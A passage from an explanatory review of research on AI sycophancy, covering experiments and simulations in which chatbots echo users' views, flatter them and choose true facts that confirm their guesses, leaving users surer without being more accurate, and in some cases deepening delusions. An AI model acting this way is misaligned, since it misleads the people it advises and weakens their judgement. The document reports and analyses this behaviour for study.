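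The premium can remain large even when agreement provides almost no evidence. With a chatbot that agrees automatically nine times in ten, the doctor, who was already 70 percent sure, becomes 71 percent sure after agreement and 37 percent sure after disagreement. Almost all of this 34-point premium comes from the drop after disagreement. An experiment that only compares people whose advisor agreed with people whose advisor disagreed therefore cannot show that agreement made anyone overconfident. It also needs to measure confidence before the advice, as Yaniv and colleagues did, or in a group that receives no advice.

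For numerical estimates, it is less obvious why close advice should be reassuring at all. If two people's errors are independent and follow bell curves with known variances *u* and *v*, the best weighted average of their estimates has an error variance of

*uv* / (*u* + *v*).

This formula does not include the distance between the two estimates, so a judge who averages two equally good estimates halves the variance whether they are 20 kilometres apart or 300.

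The distance between the two guesses is informative when the judge does not know how accurate they are, as is usually the case. Suppose people's guesses have a standard deviation of 50 kilometres for half of all pairs of cities and 200 kilometres for the other half, and the judge cannot tell which pairs are which. If an independent advisor's guess is 20 kilometres from the judge's, there is a 79 percent chance that the pair is one of the easier ones. If it is 300 kilometres away, the pair is almost certainly one of the harder ones. The judge should be more confident after the closer advice because it suggests that both guesses are accurate.

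Pfänder, De Courson and Mercier (2025), in *How wise is the crowd*, extend this reasoning to groups, using simulations and analytical arguments to show that people whose independent and unbiased estimates converge tend to be more accurate under a wide range of conditions. The instinct to trust people who agree is therefore often sound, but it depends on their estimates being independent. If someone selects an advisor for being 20 kilometres from the judge's guess, or a chatbot stays within 20 kilometres of whatever number the user types, the gap will be the same for easy and hard pairs, so it gives no information about the accuracy of either guess.

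Whether people are making a mistake also depends on what they know about the advisor. Schultze and colleagues' students had good reason to feel reassured, since they believed a skilled stranger was advising them. Pescetelli and Yeung's participants were not told that the advisors' answers depended on their own. Those without feedback had little besides agreement to judge the advisors by, so their trust was understandable. The calorie experiment is stronger evidence of an error in reasoning, because its participants knew that the experimenters had selected opinions close to their own.

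Even so, people can take the quality of advice into account when they choose whom to ask. *Do we prefer consensual advice* (Wanzel, 2019) reports six studies of advice from dependent and independent sources. People preferred dependent advice only when deciding how much weight to give it. When they could choose between the two kinds, they picked whichever was more accurate, regardless of how consistent it was. The problem therefore seems to start once people notice that the opinions match. The doctor who types "I think this is gout" is in much the same position as the participants in the calorie experiment, except that the doctor isn't told why the answer might match.

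## Do people treat a chatbot's agreement as a second opinion?

People who talk to an agreeable chatbot often end up more confident in their views than people who talk to a critical one, and many do not notice that the chatbot is agreeable. But in a large experiment where people made some decisions with a chatbot and some without, ordinary AI advice moved choices away from people's initial views, even though it was slanted in the user's favour. The studies compared agreeable chatbots with different alternatives and measured different outcomes, so their results conflict less than they seem to.

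### Asking an AI who was in the wrong

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied what happens when people ask an AI about a quarrel. They found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than humans did, even when the actions were deceptive or illegal. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, a single exchange with a sycophantic AI made people less willing to take responsibility.

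Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint describes two experiments. In one, 804 people imagined themselves as the narrator of a dispute in which Reddit users had judged the narrator to be in the wrong. Some read an AI reply that took the narrator's side, and others read one that agreed with the Reddit users. Those who read the supportive reply rated themselves 2.07 points more in the right on a seven-point scale than the others did. In the other experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI over eight rounds. Those who talked to a sycophantic version rated themselves 1.03 points more in the right than those who talked to the other version, and were 0.49 points less willing to make amends. The researchers had checked that the sycophantic version endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models did.

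In both experiments, people rated the sycophantic replies about 9 percent higher in quality and trusted the AI more. The sycophantic AI was also less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or their point of view, so participants heard much of their own side of the story repeated, with what seemed to be an outsider's endorsement.

The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the effect was the same when the researchers told participants that the reply came from an AI, or gave it a neutral, machine-like tone. This is not very surprising, because people can know that an advisor is an AI without knowing how readily it takes their side. Even knowing that might not be enough, since participants in the calorie experiment knew they were seeing opinions selected for being close to their own and still became more confident.

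Everyone in the preprint's two experiments got a reply from an AI, so it is unclear how much of the gap came from the supportive AI raising people's ratings and how much from the critical one lowering them.

The first experiment at least has the Reddit verdicts as an outside standard. In the second, neither the AI nor the researchers heard from the other person in the conflict, so nobody can know whether the participants who felt more in the right were mistaken.

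### Political and policy opinions

Rathje and colleagues (2025) studied conversations with chatbots about four polarised political issues. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) summarises the results: sycophantic conversations made people's attitudes more extreme and increased their certainty. Participants also regarded the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, so they took agreement as a sign of impartiality. But these effects came from chatbots that the researchers had instructed to agree or disagree. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* reports that Rathje and colleagues found no effect on attitudes from standard models.

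The same paper summarises a study by Sun and Wang (2026) that separated agreement from flattery in conversations about self-driving cars. Agreement without flattery increased people's trust in the AI but hardly changed their attitudes to the cars. Users who watch only for flattery will therefore miss when an AI gains their trust by agreeing with them.

In their own experiment, Naveed and Fain had 200 Americans discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one of four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. One was the ordinary model, one had instructions to judge claims on their merits, and two had instructions to be agreeable, one more strongly than the other. On a benchmark where a neutral model would side with the user half the time, the ordinary version did so 71.7 percent of the time, the merits version 54.8 percent and the most agreeable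 version 89.5 percent.

Participants' confidence in their opinions rose by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale. The rise did not differ significantly between versions of the chatbot, so there was no sign in the experiment that people discounted the one that would agree with almost anyone. But Naveed and Fain had no control group without a chatbot, and putting an opinion into words for a few minutes might raise confidence by itself.

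Confidence fell in 13.9 percent of discussions with the merits version and 3.6 percent of those with the ordinary one, although the overall evidence for a difference among the four versions was borderline. Participants also trusted the merits version less, with an average rating of 3.73 out of 5 compared with 4.26 for the ordinary one. This resembles the earlier finding that people without feedback judge advisors by how often the advisors agree with them. Participants may also have disliked the merits version's manner, since they rated it less respectful and the instructions affected tone as well as agreement.

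### Beliefs with a right answer

Researchers cannot easily tell when someone is too sure of a political opinion, because political opinions have no agreed right answers. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) used a task with right and wrong answers. Twenty-four undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning tried to repair two programs, one that predicted people's incomes and another that predicted wine quality. The researchers had planted four faults in each. Students wrote down their theories about the faults, then worked with a chatbot for 10 to 15 minutes, starting from those theories. Each student used a highly sycophantic chatbot for one program and a less sycophantic one for the other.

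Before and after each session, students rated 12 statements about the program from −100 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true). The researchers reversed the sign of ratings for false statements, so that positive numbers always meant confidence in the right answer, and then averaged the ratings. For example, a student who rated one true statement 80 and one false statement 40 would score (80 − 40)/2 = 20 on those two. The score falls when a student becomes more confident in a mistaken belief.

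Scores rose significantly after students used the less sycophantic chatbot but not after they used the sycophantic one. The difference was clearest for initially wrong beliefs, which the less sycophantic chatbot shifted towards the truth and the sycophantic one left about the same. The sycophantic chatbot's agreement therefore did not make students significantly surer of their mistakes, but they stayed more confident than they would have been with a more critical advisor. With the less sycophantic chatbot, students achieved on average 49 percent of the possible improvement in their program's predictions, compared with 5 percent with the sycophantic one.

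In interviews afterwards, half the students said they had noticed no difference between the chatbots. Another five (21 percent) noticed a difference but attributed it to things like formatting or depth of explanation. Only seven described a difference related to sycophancy, so 71 percent missed it. Students also rated the two chatbots about equally helpful and reliable. One student, who had not asked open-ended questions, thought this was why the sycophantic chatbot had offered no alternatives. Pilot tests supported this explanation, since the two chatbots behaved similarly when users asked open questions that revealed little about their own beliefs.

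This experiment probably exaggerates how much the choice between commercial chatbots matters. Bo and colleagues instructed one chatbot to validate mistakes. They also gave both chatbots a list of the student's apparent misconceptions, written by a helper model that could see the solutions, so the less sycophantic chatbot was unusually well equipped to correct people.

### What changes when some people get no chatbot

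*AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, by John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann, includes the comparison that these studies lack. Its 1,510 American participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30 that economists and other social scientists study. They decided, for example, how much of $3 to give to a stranger, how to divide $1,000 between savings and a stock fund, and how much tax somebody owed. Seven of the 30 decisions had an objectively correct answer.

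For each decision, participants first said which way they were leaning. They then made some decisions without a chat and others after chatting for about three minutes with either an ordinary chatbot or one given an extra instruction to help them feel confident in their leaning. A ready-made opening message stated the participant's leaning, and participants sent it unedited in about 86 percent of chats. The chatbot therefore nearly always had the user's view before it gave any advice.

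The ordinary chatbot gave 63 percent more arguments for that view than against it, and on average it was more agreeable than disagreeable in all 30 tasks. An AI model made these ratings from the transcripts, and human raters who checked a sample broadly agreed with them.

Conlon and Schwardmann then measured whether people who leaned in opposite directions ended up further apart. Without a chatbot, the final choices of the two groups differed by about one standard deviation, a measure of how much people's choices typically vary. Talking to the ordinary chatbot narrowed this gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth, although the gap might be expected to widen if users took the chatbot's slanted arguments at face value. The estimated gap shrank in 25 of the 30 tasks. In the only task with even weak statistical evidence of widening, people said how much they would pay for two bags of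 coffee.

One conversation suggests how a chatbot can agree with someone and still change their decision. A participant was leaning towards putting little of their $3 into a fund shared with two strangers. The ordinary chatbot agreed that holding back was tempting. It also calculated that each dollar contributed would return only 40 cents to the participant, although the group would gain overall. When the participant asked what it would do, it suggested a moderate contribution, and the participant put in $1.61. Another participant with the same leaning contributed nothing after talking to the more sycophantic chatbot, which encouraged them to trust their instincts.

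The extra instruction raised the average share of supporting arguments from 62 to 77 percent. The table shows each chatbot's effect on the results compared with no chat, in standard deviations, after adjusting for differences between people and tasks.

| Outcome | Ordinary chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the choices of people with opposite leanings | −0.21 | −0.04 (not significant) |
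| Gap between their confidence in each direction | −0.05 (not significant) | +0.12 |
| Size of errors on tasks with a correct answer | −0.12 | −0.04 (not significant) |
| Certainty about the final choice, tasks with a correct answer | +0.14 | +0.17 |
| Certainty about the final choice, other tasks | +0.12 | +0.19 |

Extra sycophancy removed most of the convergence in choices, but it did not push choices further apart than they were without a chatbot. The second row shows how confident people were that the best choice lay in one direction rather than the other. On this measure, the more sycophantic chatbot did move people with opposite leanings further apart. The airline-distance experiments showed a similar split between answers and confidence.

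### How a user could correct for sycophancy

Conlon and Schwardmann use a simple model to explain how slanted advice can bring people together. The AI has noisy evidence *s* about the best answer *θ*, so *s* = *θ* + *ε*, where *ε* is the noise. It prefers messages on the user's side but dislikes misrepresenting its evidence. It therefore chooses the message *m* that maximises

−(*m* − *s*)² + 2*βdm*.

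Here *d* is +1 if the user leans towards a higher answer and −1 if the user leans towards a lower one, and *β* is the strength of the AI's sycophancy. The best message is

*m* = *s* + *βd* = *θ* + *ε* + *βd*,

which is the truth plus noise plus a tilt towards the user's leaning.

A user who knows the average size of the tilt subtracts it from the message. The user then averages the result with their own estimate, giving weight *w* to the AI. This weight is higher when the AI's evidence is precise and lower when the size of the tilt is hard to predict. If two users with opposite leanings start a distance *D* apart and both expect a tilt of *b*, the distance between them changes by

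*w*[2(*β* − *b*) − *D*].

Suppose one manager thinks a project will take 8 weeks and another thinks it will take 14. The AI's evidence points to 11 weeks, and both managers give its advice half the weight in their final estimates. If the AI tilts its answer 2 weeks toward each manager's view, it tells the first 9 weeks and the second 13. If both managers expect that tilt, they correct the advice to 11 weeks, and their final estimates are 9.5 and 12.5 weeks. The table compares this result with three other cases.

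| Actual tilt | Tilt the managers expect | Final estimates | Gap (6 weeks at the start) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 2 weeks | 9.5 and 12.5 | 3 weeks |
| 2 weeks | none | 8.5 and 13.5 | 5 weeks |
| 4 weeks | 2 weeks | 8.5 and 13.5 | 5 weeks |
| 4 weeks | none | 7.5 and 14.5 | 7 weeks |

In the first row, sycophancy does no harm, because the managers reach the same estimates they would have reached with an impartial AI. The third row resembles the experiment's more sycophantic chatbot, whose tilt was larger than people were used to. Advice moves the managers' estimates further apart only in the last row, where the unexpected part of the tilt is more than half the initial gap between their estimates.

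The managers in the second row take slanted advice at face value, and they still end up closer together than they began. The convergence that Conlon and Schwardmann found therefore does not by itself show that people correct for sycophancy, because people who had never heard of it could also converge, though by less.

The model also assumes a fixed tilt, which makes correction easier than it often is. A user who knows the tilt can subtract it from the AI's message and recover the underlying evidence. The user can't do this with a chatbot that agrees automatically, like the one in the gout example, because its "yes" doesn't show what it would otherwise have said. The model therefore suits advice given as a number or a mixture of arguments better than a plain yes or no.

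### Whether frequent users have learned to correct for it

Conlon and Schwardmann found that the ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap in choices by 0.26 standard deviations among people who used AI tools at least weekly, but by only 0.10 among less frequent users. They interpret this as frequent users correcting better for the usual tilt because they have learned it from experience.

But frequent users may instead give AI advice more weight. They rated the experiment's conversations as considerably more useful than other participants did, and in the model a larger weight, *w*, also brings people closer together. The results for the more sycophantic chatbot help separate the two explanations. Under the formula, an unexpected increase in tilt widens the gap by 2*w* times the increase, whatever tilt users originally expected. If both groups gave the AI equal weight and differed only in the tilt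 they expected, extra sycophancy should have reduced convergence equally in each. Instead, convergence fell by about 0.23 standard deviations among frequent users and 0.06 among the others. This suggests that frequent users gave the chatbot more weight, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule out that they also corrected for its tilt.

Bo and colleagues found a pattern that fits correction better. Their statistical model implies that, compared with the less sycophantic chatbot, the sycophantic one lowered accuracy scores by about 22 points among less frequent chatbot users but by only about 4 among frequent users. This is weak evidence, because the study had only 24 students and most of them used chatbots every day.

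People also seem to be poor at noticing when a chatbot is more sycophantic than usual. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot only 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on five-point scales, and they were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again. These small differences suggest that people do not want more sycophancy than they already get, but also that most participants did not notice the extra sycophancy, which they would have to do to correct for it.

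### What experts expected and what other models do

Most researchers did not expect the ordinary chatbot to bring people's choices closer together, as it did in the experiment. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 experts, mainly from economics, psychology and computer science. About 85 percent correctly predicted that the chatbot would be sycophantic. But 82 percent predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would drive people's choices further apart, and only 10 percent predicted convergence at least as large as the experiment found. The survey asked about sycophancy first, which may have encouraged the experts to predict that it would have a strong effect.

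The result would matter less if the experiment's chatbot had been unusually restrained, so the researchers sent the experiment's opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, including several that were current in September 2026. Measured by the share of supporting arguments, about 74 percent were less sycophantic than the experiment's ordinary chatbot, and all were less sycophantic than its more sycophantic version. Sycophancy showed no significant trend after 2024.

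This makes the ordinary chatbot a better guide to everyday use than the more sycophantic one, at least for economic decisions of this kind. But the comparison covers only first replies to short messages. The experiment's conversations lasted at most four minutes, so they cannot show what happens when a user repeatedly pushes back over a long conversation.

### Why the studies reach different results

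Differences in comparison groups explain much of the apparent conflict. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, choices ended up 0.17 standard deviations further apart with the more sycophantic chatbot than with the ordinary one. The decisions made without a chatbot show that this difference arose because the ordinary chatbot brought people's choices closer together and the more sycophantic one mostly did not. Without those decisions, the result might have suggested that sycophancy pushes people towards extremes. Cheng and colleagues' results could have a similar explanation, because they compared against an AI that did not take the user's side. In Naveed and Fain's experiment, too, the clearest difference in confidence was that it fell more often after people talked to the critical version.

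The studies also measured different outcomes, and the same advice can affect choices, attitudes, trust and confidence differently. Sun and Wang found that agreement increased trust but barely changed attitudes. Conlon and Schwardmann found that extra sycophancy made people's confidence diverge but not their choices. AI advice could therefore improve people's decisions and also make them too sure of those decisions.

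The stronger effects mostly come from chatbots that researchers had told to agree. Rathje and colleagues found no change in attitudes with standard models, and Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot did not significantly increase the differences between people's choices or confidence. Cheng and colleagues' live experiment is a partial exception, because its sycophantic chatbot behaved much like the commercial models of 2025.

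The information an AI has probably matters too. A chatbot helping someone estimate a tax bill can apply the rules correctly even while it praises the user's first guess. But when a user describes a quarrel, the chatbot has only one side of the story, so there may be little other information to offset its agreement. Conlon and Schwardmann say that sycophancy may have stronger effects on subjects tied to people's identity. In their experiment, the ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.07 standard deviations on moral decisions and 0.16 on the rest, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

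### Whether the extra confidence is justified

People can be right to become more confident after talking to a chatbot, because the conversation may have improved their answer. In the gout example, a chatbot that never agrees automatically raises the doctor's accuracy by 10 percentage points, so the doctor's average confidence in the final diagnosis should also rise by 10 points. If the chatbot automatically agrees 60 percent of the time, both should rise by only 4 points. If confidence was about right beforehand, it is excessive when it rises by more than accuracy does.

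Conlon and Schwardmann measured both accuracy and certainty in the seven tasks with a correct answer. With the ordinary chatbot, people's errors shrank by 0.12 standard deviations and their certainty ratings rose by 0.14, so at least some of the added certainty was justified. Because the two figures measure different things, comparing them does not show whether people became too certain.

Comparing the two chatbots is more informative. With the more sycophantic one, people's errors fell by only 0.04 standard deviations, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, while their certainty rose at least as much as with the other chatbot. This pattern would appear if people treated an echo as a second opinion. However, the evidence that the two chatbots affected people's accuracy differently is weak. Without the adjustment for differences between people and tasks, the reductions in error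 were nearly the same, at 0.12 and 0.10.

Bo and colleagues tested for unwarranted confidence more directly, by scoring each student's confidence against the truth, and found that sycophancy preserved overconfidence. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* provides a third test, a rule-discovery experiment in which 557 people tried to find a hidden rule and their answers could be plainly right or wrong. Cheng and colleagues' study of Reddit disputes comes close to such a test if the forum's verdict counts as the right answer. Their live experiment and the political and policy studies show differences or changes in conviction, but not whether people ended up surer than they should have been.

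Even in the studies with correct answers, participants read arguments and facts along with the chatbot's agreement, and any of these could have affected their confidence. None of these experiments directly tested whether people treat an echo as a second opinion. Such a test would give everyone the same reply, but truthfully tell some that the AI had written it before learning their view and others that it had written it afterwards. If the two groups became equally confident, they would be giving no weight to the difference between an echo and an independent judgement.

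## What happens when the AI also supplies the evidence, round after round?

A chatbot that agrees with a user usually adds facts, examples or arguments, and the user can reply to get more. If the chatbot picks them to fit the user's stated view, they can mislead even when every one is true. They may also lead the user to state the view more firmly, which affects what the chatbot picks next.

Confidence builds up most simply when the user counts the same agreement several times. Suppose the doctor who is 70 percent sure of gout asks the question three times in slightly different words, and the chatbot agrees each time. If the doctor treats each reply as an independent opinion with a likelihood ratio of 4, the odds of gout rise from 2.33 to 9.33, then 37, then 149. The doctor's confidence rises from 70 percent to 90, then 97, then 99.

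But the chatbot reads its own earlier answers before it writes the next one. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) notes that Claude tries to stay consistent within a conversation, which makes it harder to change direction. If the later replies just follow the first, they add no evidence, and the doctor should still be only 90 percent sure. The doctor thinks the chance of being wrong is 1 in 150, when it is really about 1 in 10. If the first reply was also partly an echo, as with the chatbot that agrees automatically 60 percent of the time, the real chance is about 1 in 4.

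### How true examples can mislead

In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2-4-6 fitted a hidden rule, and asked them to find the rule by proposing other sets of three. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. According to *Failing to Falsify* (2026), only 6 of the 29 participants were right the first time they announced an answer, though 21 found the rule eventually. People mostly proposed sets that fitted the rule they already had in mind. Someone who suspected "even numbers going up by 2" would try 8-10-12 and be told that it fitted, but it fits both rules. Testing a guess this way can work well when few things fit the true rule, but it fails when the guess is narrower than the true rule, because everything that fits the guess then fits the true rule too.

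A chatbot can make the same choice for the user. If the user says the rule is probably "going up by 2", the chatbot can offer 8-10-12 as another example. The example is genuine, and the user goes wrong only because they never see 3-8-20.

Ordinary chatbots select arguments in a similar way. In Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, the ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise a consideration when it supported the user's leaning. The difference was already 23 points in replies to the standard opening messages, so the selection did not depend on arguments that users made later.

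### Why users grow surer without getting closer to the truth

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, by Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths, works out what such selection does to someone who otherwise reasons perfectly. The user gives each hypothesis *h* a probability p(*h*) and tells the chatbot one hypothesis, *h\**, chosen with that probability, so someone who thinks a rule is 70 percent likely states it 70 percent of the time. The chatbot then picks an example *d* from those that *h\** would produce, and the user applies Bayes' rule as if *d* were a fair sample of the world.

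To find the average belief afterwards, multiply the user's new belief in *h* after each example by how often that example turns up, and add the results:

Σ*d* [p(*d* | *h*) p(*h*) / Σ*h′* p(*d* | *h′*) p(*h′*)] × [Σ*h\** p(*d* | *h\**) p(*h\**)] = p(*h*).

The last sum is how often *d* appears. Because the chatbot takes its examples from the users' own hypotheses, this sum equals the denominator of Bayes' rule, and the two cancel. The average belief in each hypothesis is therefore the same after the conversation as before, whatever the truth is.

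Suppose a hidden rule is "any even numbers", but users give that rule a 30 percent chance and give "even numbers going up by 2" a 70 percent chance. Suppose also that one in ten sets of even numbers goes up by 2. The 70 percent of users who state the narrow rule see a set like 8-10-12, and their confidence in that rule rises to 0.7/(0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1), or 96 percent. Of the 30 percent who state the correct rule, one in ten sees such a set by chance and also becomes 96 percent sure of the narrow rule. The others see a set like 10-4-22, which rules out the narrow rule. So 73 percent of users end up 96 percent sure of the narrow rule and 27 percent end up certain it is wrong, but average confidence in it is still 70 percent.

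With fair examples of the correct rule, only one user in ten would see a set going up by 2, and average confidence in the wrong rule would fall from 70 to about 10 percent.

If the conversations continue, each user eventually becomes certain of one rule. Seventy percent settle on the narrow rule and 30 percent on the other. These shares would be the same if the narrow rule were correct, because the examples reflect only what users already believe.

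The unchanged average depends on how users choose what to say. If everyone stated the hypothesis they found most likely, they would all state the narrow rule and become 96 percent sure of it, and the average would rise too. The derivation may therefore understate the harm. It may also overstate it, because it assumes the chatbot takes every example from the user's hypothesis. In Conlon and Schwardmann's conversations, 38 percent of the considerations the ordinary chatbot raised went against the user's leaning.

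### An experiment with a hidden rule

Batista and Griffiths tested their prediction on 557 people with a version of Wason's task. The hidden rule was that all three numbers had to be even. Everyone first saw 2-4-6, guessed the rule and rated the guess from 0 (certainly incorrect) to 100 (certainly correct). OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Chat then gave them two more sets of three numbers, and they guessed and rated again after each. The researchers gave the chatbot different instructions for different groups.

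| Examples from the chatbot | Found the rule | Change in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random sets of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Sets chosen to break the user's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Sets chosen to fit the user's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on choosing sets (ordinary chatbot) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

With the ordinary chatbot, people became slightly surer of their guesses, although about 94 percent of them were wrong. People who saw random sets were five times as likely to find the rule, yet their confidence fell sharply. That drop accounts for most of the gap in confidence, so the ordinary chatbot affected confidence mainly by preventing the doubts that random sets would have raised.

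A fifth group talked to a chatbot that was instructed to be enthusiastic and validating but not instructed on which sets to show. In that group, 11.8 percent found the rule, so praise did no obvious harm beyond what the ordinary chatbot did. This fits the idea that the choice of examples matters more than the tone.

The evidence on discovery is weaker than the table suggests. Batista and Griffiths planned to compare sets that fitted the guess with sets that broke it, and the difference between 8.4 and 14.1 percent was not statistically significant. The larger difference, between random sets and the ordinary chatbot, came from an exploratory comparison. Sets that broke a guess may have helped less than random ones because they could still fit a similar guess. For example, 2-8-14 rules out "going up by 2" but not "going up in equal steps".

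Batista and Griffiths also describe the ordinary chatbot as statistically equivalent to the one that deliberately confirmed guesses. But their equivalence test for discovery rates allowed a difference of up to 11.9 percentage points, which is larger than either group's discovery rate.

Dropout was also uneven, with final confidence ratings missing for 16.1 percent of people in the random group but only 1.8 percent of those who saw confirming sets. This cannot explain the random group's drop in confidence, though. Even if everyone missing from that group had gone from 0 to 100, its average would still have fallen by about 32 points.

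It is unclear how far the result extends beyond number puzzles. The task was abstract, paid $1.10 and took the typical participant about five minutes. Participants had no reason to care about the rule, and two examples from a chatbot are too few to show what happens over a long conversation.

### A simulated conversation, round by round

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated 100-round conversations between a user and a chatbot. The user starts undecided about a claim, such as whether vaccines are safe. In each round the user states a view, picking each side with a probability equal to their current belief in it. The bot then privately looks at two facts. Each fact has a 60 percent chance of pointing towards the truth and otherwise points away from it.

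Next, with probability *π*, the bot reports whatever most supports the view the user has just stated. Otherwise it reports one of the two facts at random. Finally, the user updates by Bayes' rule and the next round begins. A user who thinks the bot is impartial gives each report a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, so an undecided user becomes 99 percent sure of one side after hearing 12 more reports for it than against it.

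Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations for each value of *π* from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They counted the conversations in which the user at some point became at least 99 percent sure of the false side, which they call a catastrophic delusional spiral. With an impartial bot this almost never happened, and the settings imply a rate below 1 percent. When the bot could invent facts, the rate was significantly higher even at *π* = 0.1, and it reached 50 percent at *π* = 1. At *π* = 1 the user receives no real information and tends to end up believing whichever view they happened to state early on.

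Chandra and colleagues also simulated a bot that invented facts at random. It misled users too, but less often than the sycophantic bot at every *π* above zero, because its errors did not depend on what the user had said. Invention alone therefore does not explain the result.

They then restricted the sycophantic bot to true statements. Spirals became less common, but their rate still rose with *π* and was again significantly above an impartial bot's from *π* = 0.1. A bot can cause spirals without lying by choosing which true facts to report. Suppose the user states the false view and the bot always looks for support. Both facts point towards the truth in only 0.6 × 0.6 = 36 percent of rounds. In the other 64 percent, at least one true fact favours the false view, and the bot reports one that does. An impartial bot would report such a fact only 40 percent of the time.

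A user who knew exactly how this bot worked would give its supporting reports less weight. At least one of the two facts favours the view in 84 percent of rounds if the view is right and 64 percent if it is wrong, so the correct ratio is 1.31 instead of 1.5. An opposing report should get more weight than the user gives it, because it comes only when both facts go against the user's view.

The user's own statements turn this bias into a feedback loop. With a truthful bot that always selects facts to support the user's stated view, an undecided user still tends to move towards the truth. But once the user is more than about 71 percent sure of the false side, they state it so often that the selected facts tend to make them surer of it. The model's settings imply that about 15 percent of undecided users would eventually become 99 percent sure of the false side, compared with 0.8 percent for an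 impartial bot. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026), which builds on this model, also finds a threshold beyond which sycophantic feedback amplifies a person's initial view.

Real systems that cite their sources can also be one-sided. *DeepTRACE* (2025) tested AI research tools on debate questions and found that GPT-5's deep research mode gave one-sided answers to 54.7 percent of the questions and Copilot's to 94.8 percent.

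### When the user knows about sycophancy

Chandra and colleagues next simulated users who know that the bot may be sycophantic but not how often. These users start by treating every value of *π* as equally likely, then estimate it from the pattern of replies while working out whether the claim is true.

| | User assumes an impartial bot | User knows the bot may be sycophantic |
|---|---|---|
| Bot can invent facts | Spirals rise with *π*, to 50% at *π* = 1 | Much rarer; above the impartial rate for *π* from 0.1 to 0.5, then declining |
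| Bot reports only true facts | Fewer spirals, but above the impartial rate from *π* = 0.1 | Rare, but above the impartial rate from *π* = 0.2 and rising with *π* |

Knowing about sycophancy helped users a great deal. When the bot invented facts too often, they noticed that its reports kept matching what they had just said, and they stopped trusting it. The truthful bot misled these informed users more than the one that invented facts. Chandra and colleagues suggest that a bot choosing among true facts leaves fewer statistical traces for users to detect.

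The effect on informed users has to be small, however. Among people who start undecided, understand the bot correctly and apply Bayes' rule, at most 1 in 99 will ever become 99 percent sure of the false side, averaged over all the values of *π* they consider possible. The large effects in the simulations therefore come from users who misunderstand the bot, even though the paper's title refers to "ideal Bayesians". Chandra and colleagues reply that small increases still matter at scale, and quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman: "0.1% of a billion users is still a million people".

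Real people may do much worse than the simulated informed user. Chandra and colleagues mention Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe he was trapped in a false universe, and Allan Brooks, who became convinced that he had made a mathematical discovery. Both men suspected that their chatbots were sycophantic, yet their delusions continued. Participants in the calorie experiment had a milder version of this problem, even though they knew how the opinions had been selected.

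### How often real chatbots select for the user

The simulations depend heavily on *π*. Chandra and colleagues estimate it at 50 to 70 percent for leading models, based on SycEval, which tests whether models give in to objections. But models are sometimes right to give in. Batista and Griffiths report that SycEval found sycophantic behaviour in 58.2 percent of cases, but that models changed a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 14.7 percent. Neither figure measures how often a chatbot selects evidence to please the user.

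Conlon and Schwardmann's conversations allow a rough alternative estimate of *π*. If an impartial chatbot would raise equal numbers of considerations for and against the user's leaning, and a fully sycophantic one would raise only supporting ones, then the ordinary chatbot's 62 percent share of supporting considerations corresponds to a *π* of about 0.24. The version told to be more sycophantic had a 77 percent share, which corresponds to about 0.54.

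The difference between those values matters in Chandra and colleagues' model. The bot's reports tend to pull even a firmly mistaken user back towards the truth if *π* is below about 0.42 and the bot reports only true facts, or if *π* is below about 0.17 and it invents facts. An ordinary chatbot that mostly sticks to the truth would therefore slow users' learning more often than it trapped them in a false belief, which is consistent with the finding that real AI advice brought people with opposite leanings closer together. However, the thresholds depend on how strong Chandra and colleagues made each fact, which was an arbitrary choice, and economic decisions may be a poor guide to conversations about conspiracies or religion.

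Real chatbots don't keep a constant *π* either. Anthropic found sycophantic behaviour in 18 percent of guidance conversations in which the user pushed back and 9 percent of those without pushback. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, with an AI model playing a user drawn to conspiracies, delusions or pseudoscience. Conversations with nearly the same overall level of a behaviour differed greatly in how that behaviour changed from turn to turn. In the ordinary chat interface, ChatGPT-5 reinforced delusions less than the older ChatGPT-4o but rarely pushed back.

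Some evidence suggests that sycophancy builds on itself. In the simulated delusional conversations that *Lost in Delusion* (2026) examines, models that had validated the user for several turns in a row tended to intervene less for the user's safety later (a correlation of about −0.33). This may be partly because the hardest conversations produce both more validation and weaker interventions. Length alone does not seem to be the cause, since the long science and mathematics conversation that Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested did not make models more agreeable. Compared with that neutral text, a long conversation in the user's own voice raised inappropriate agreement in 13 of 14 models, by up to 10.5 percentage points.

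### When the search itself follows the user

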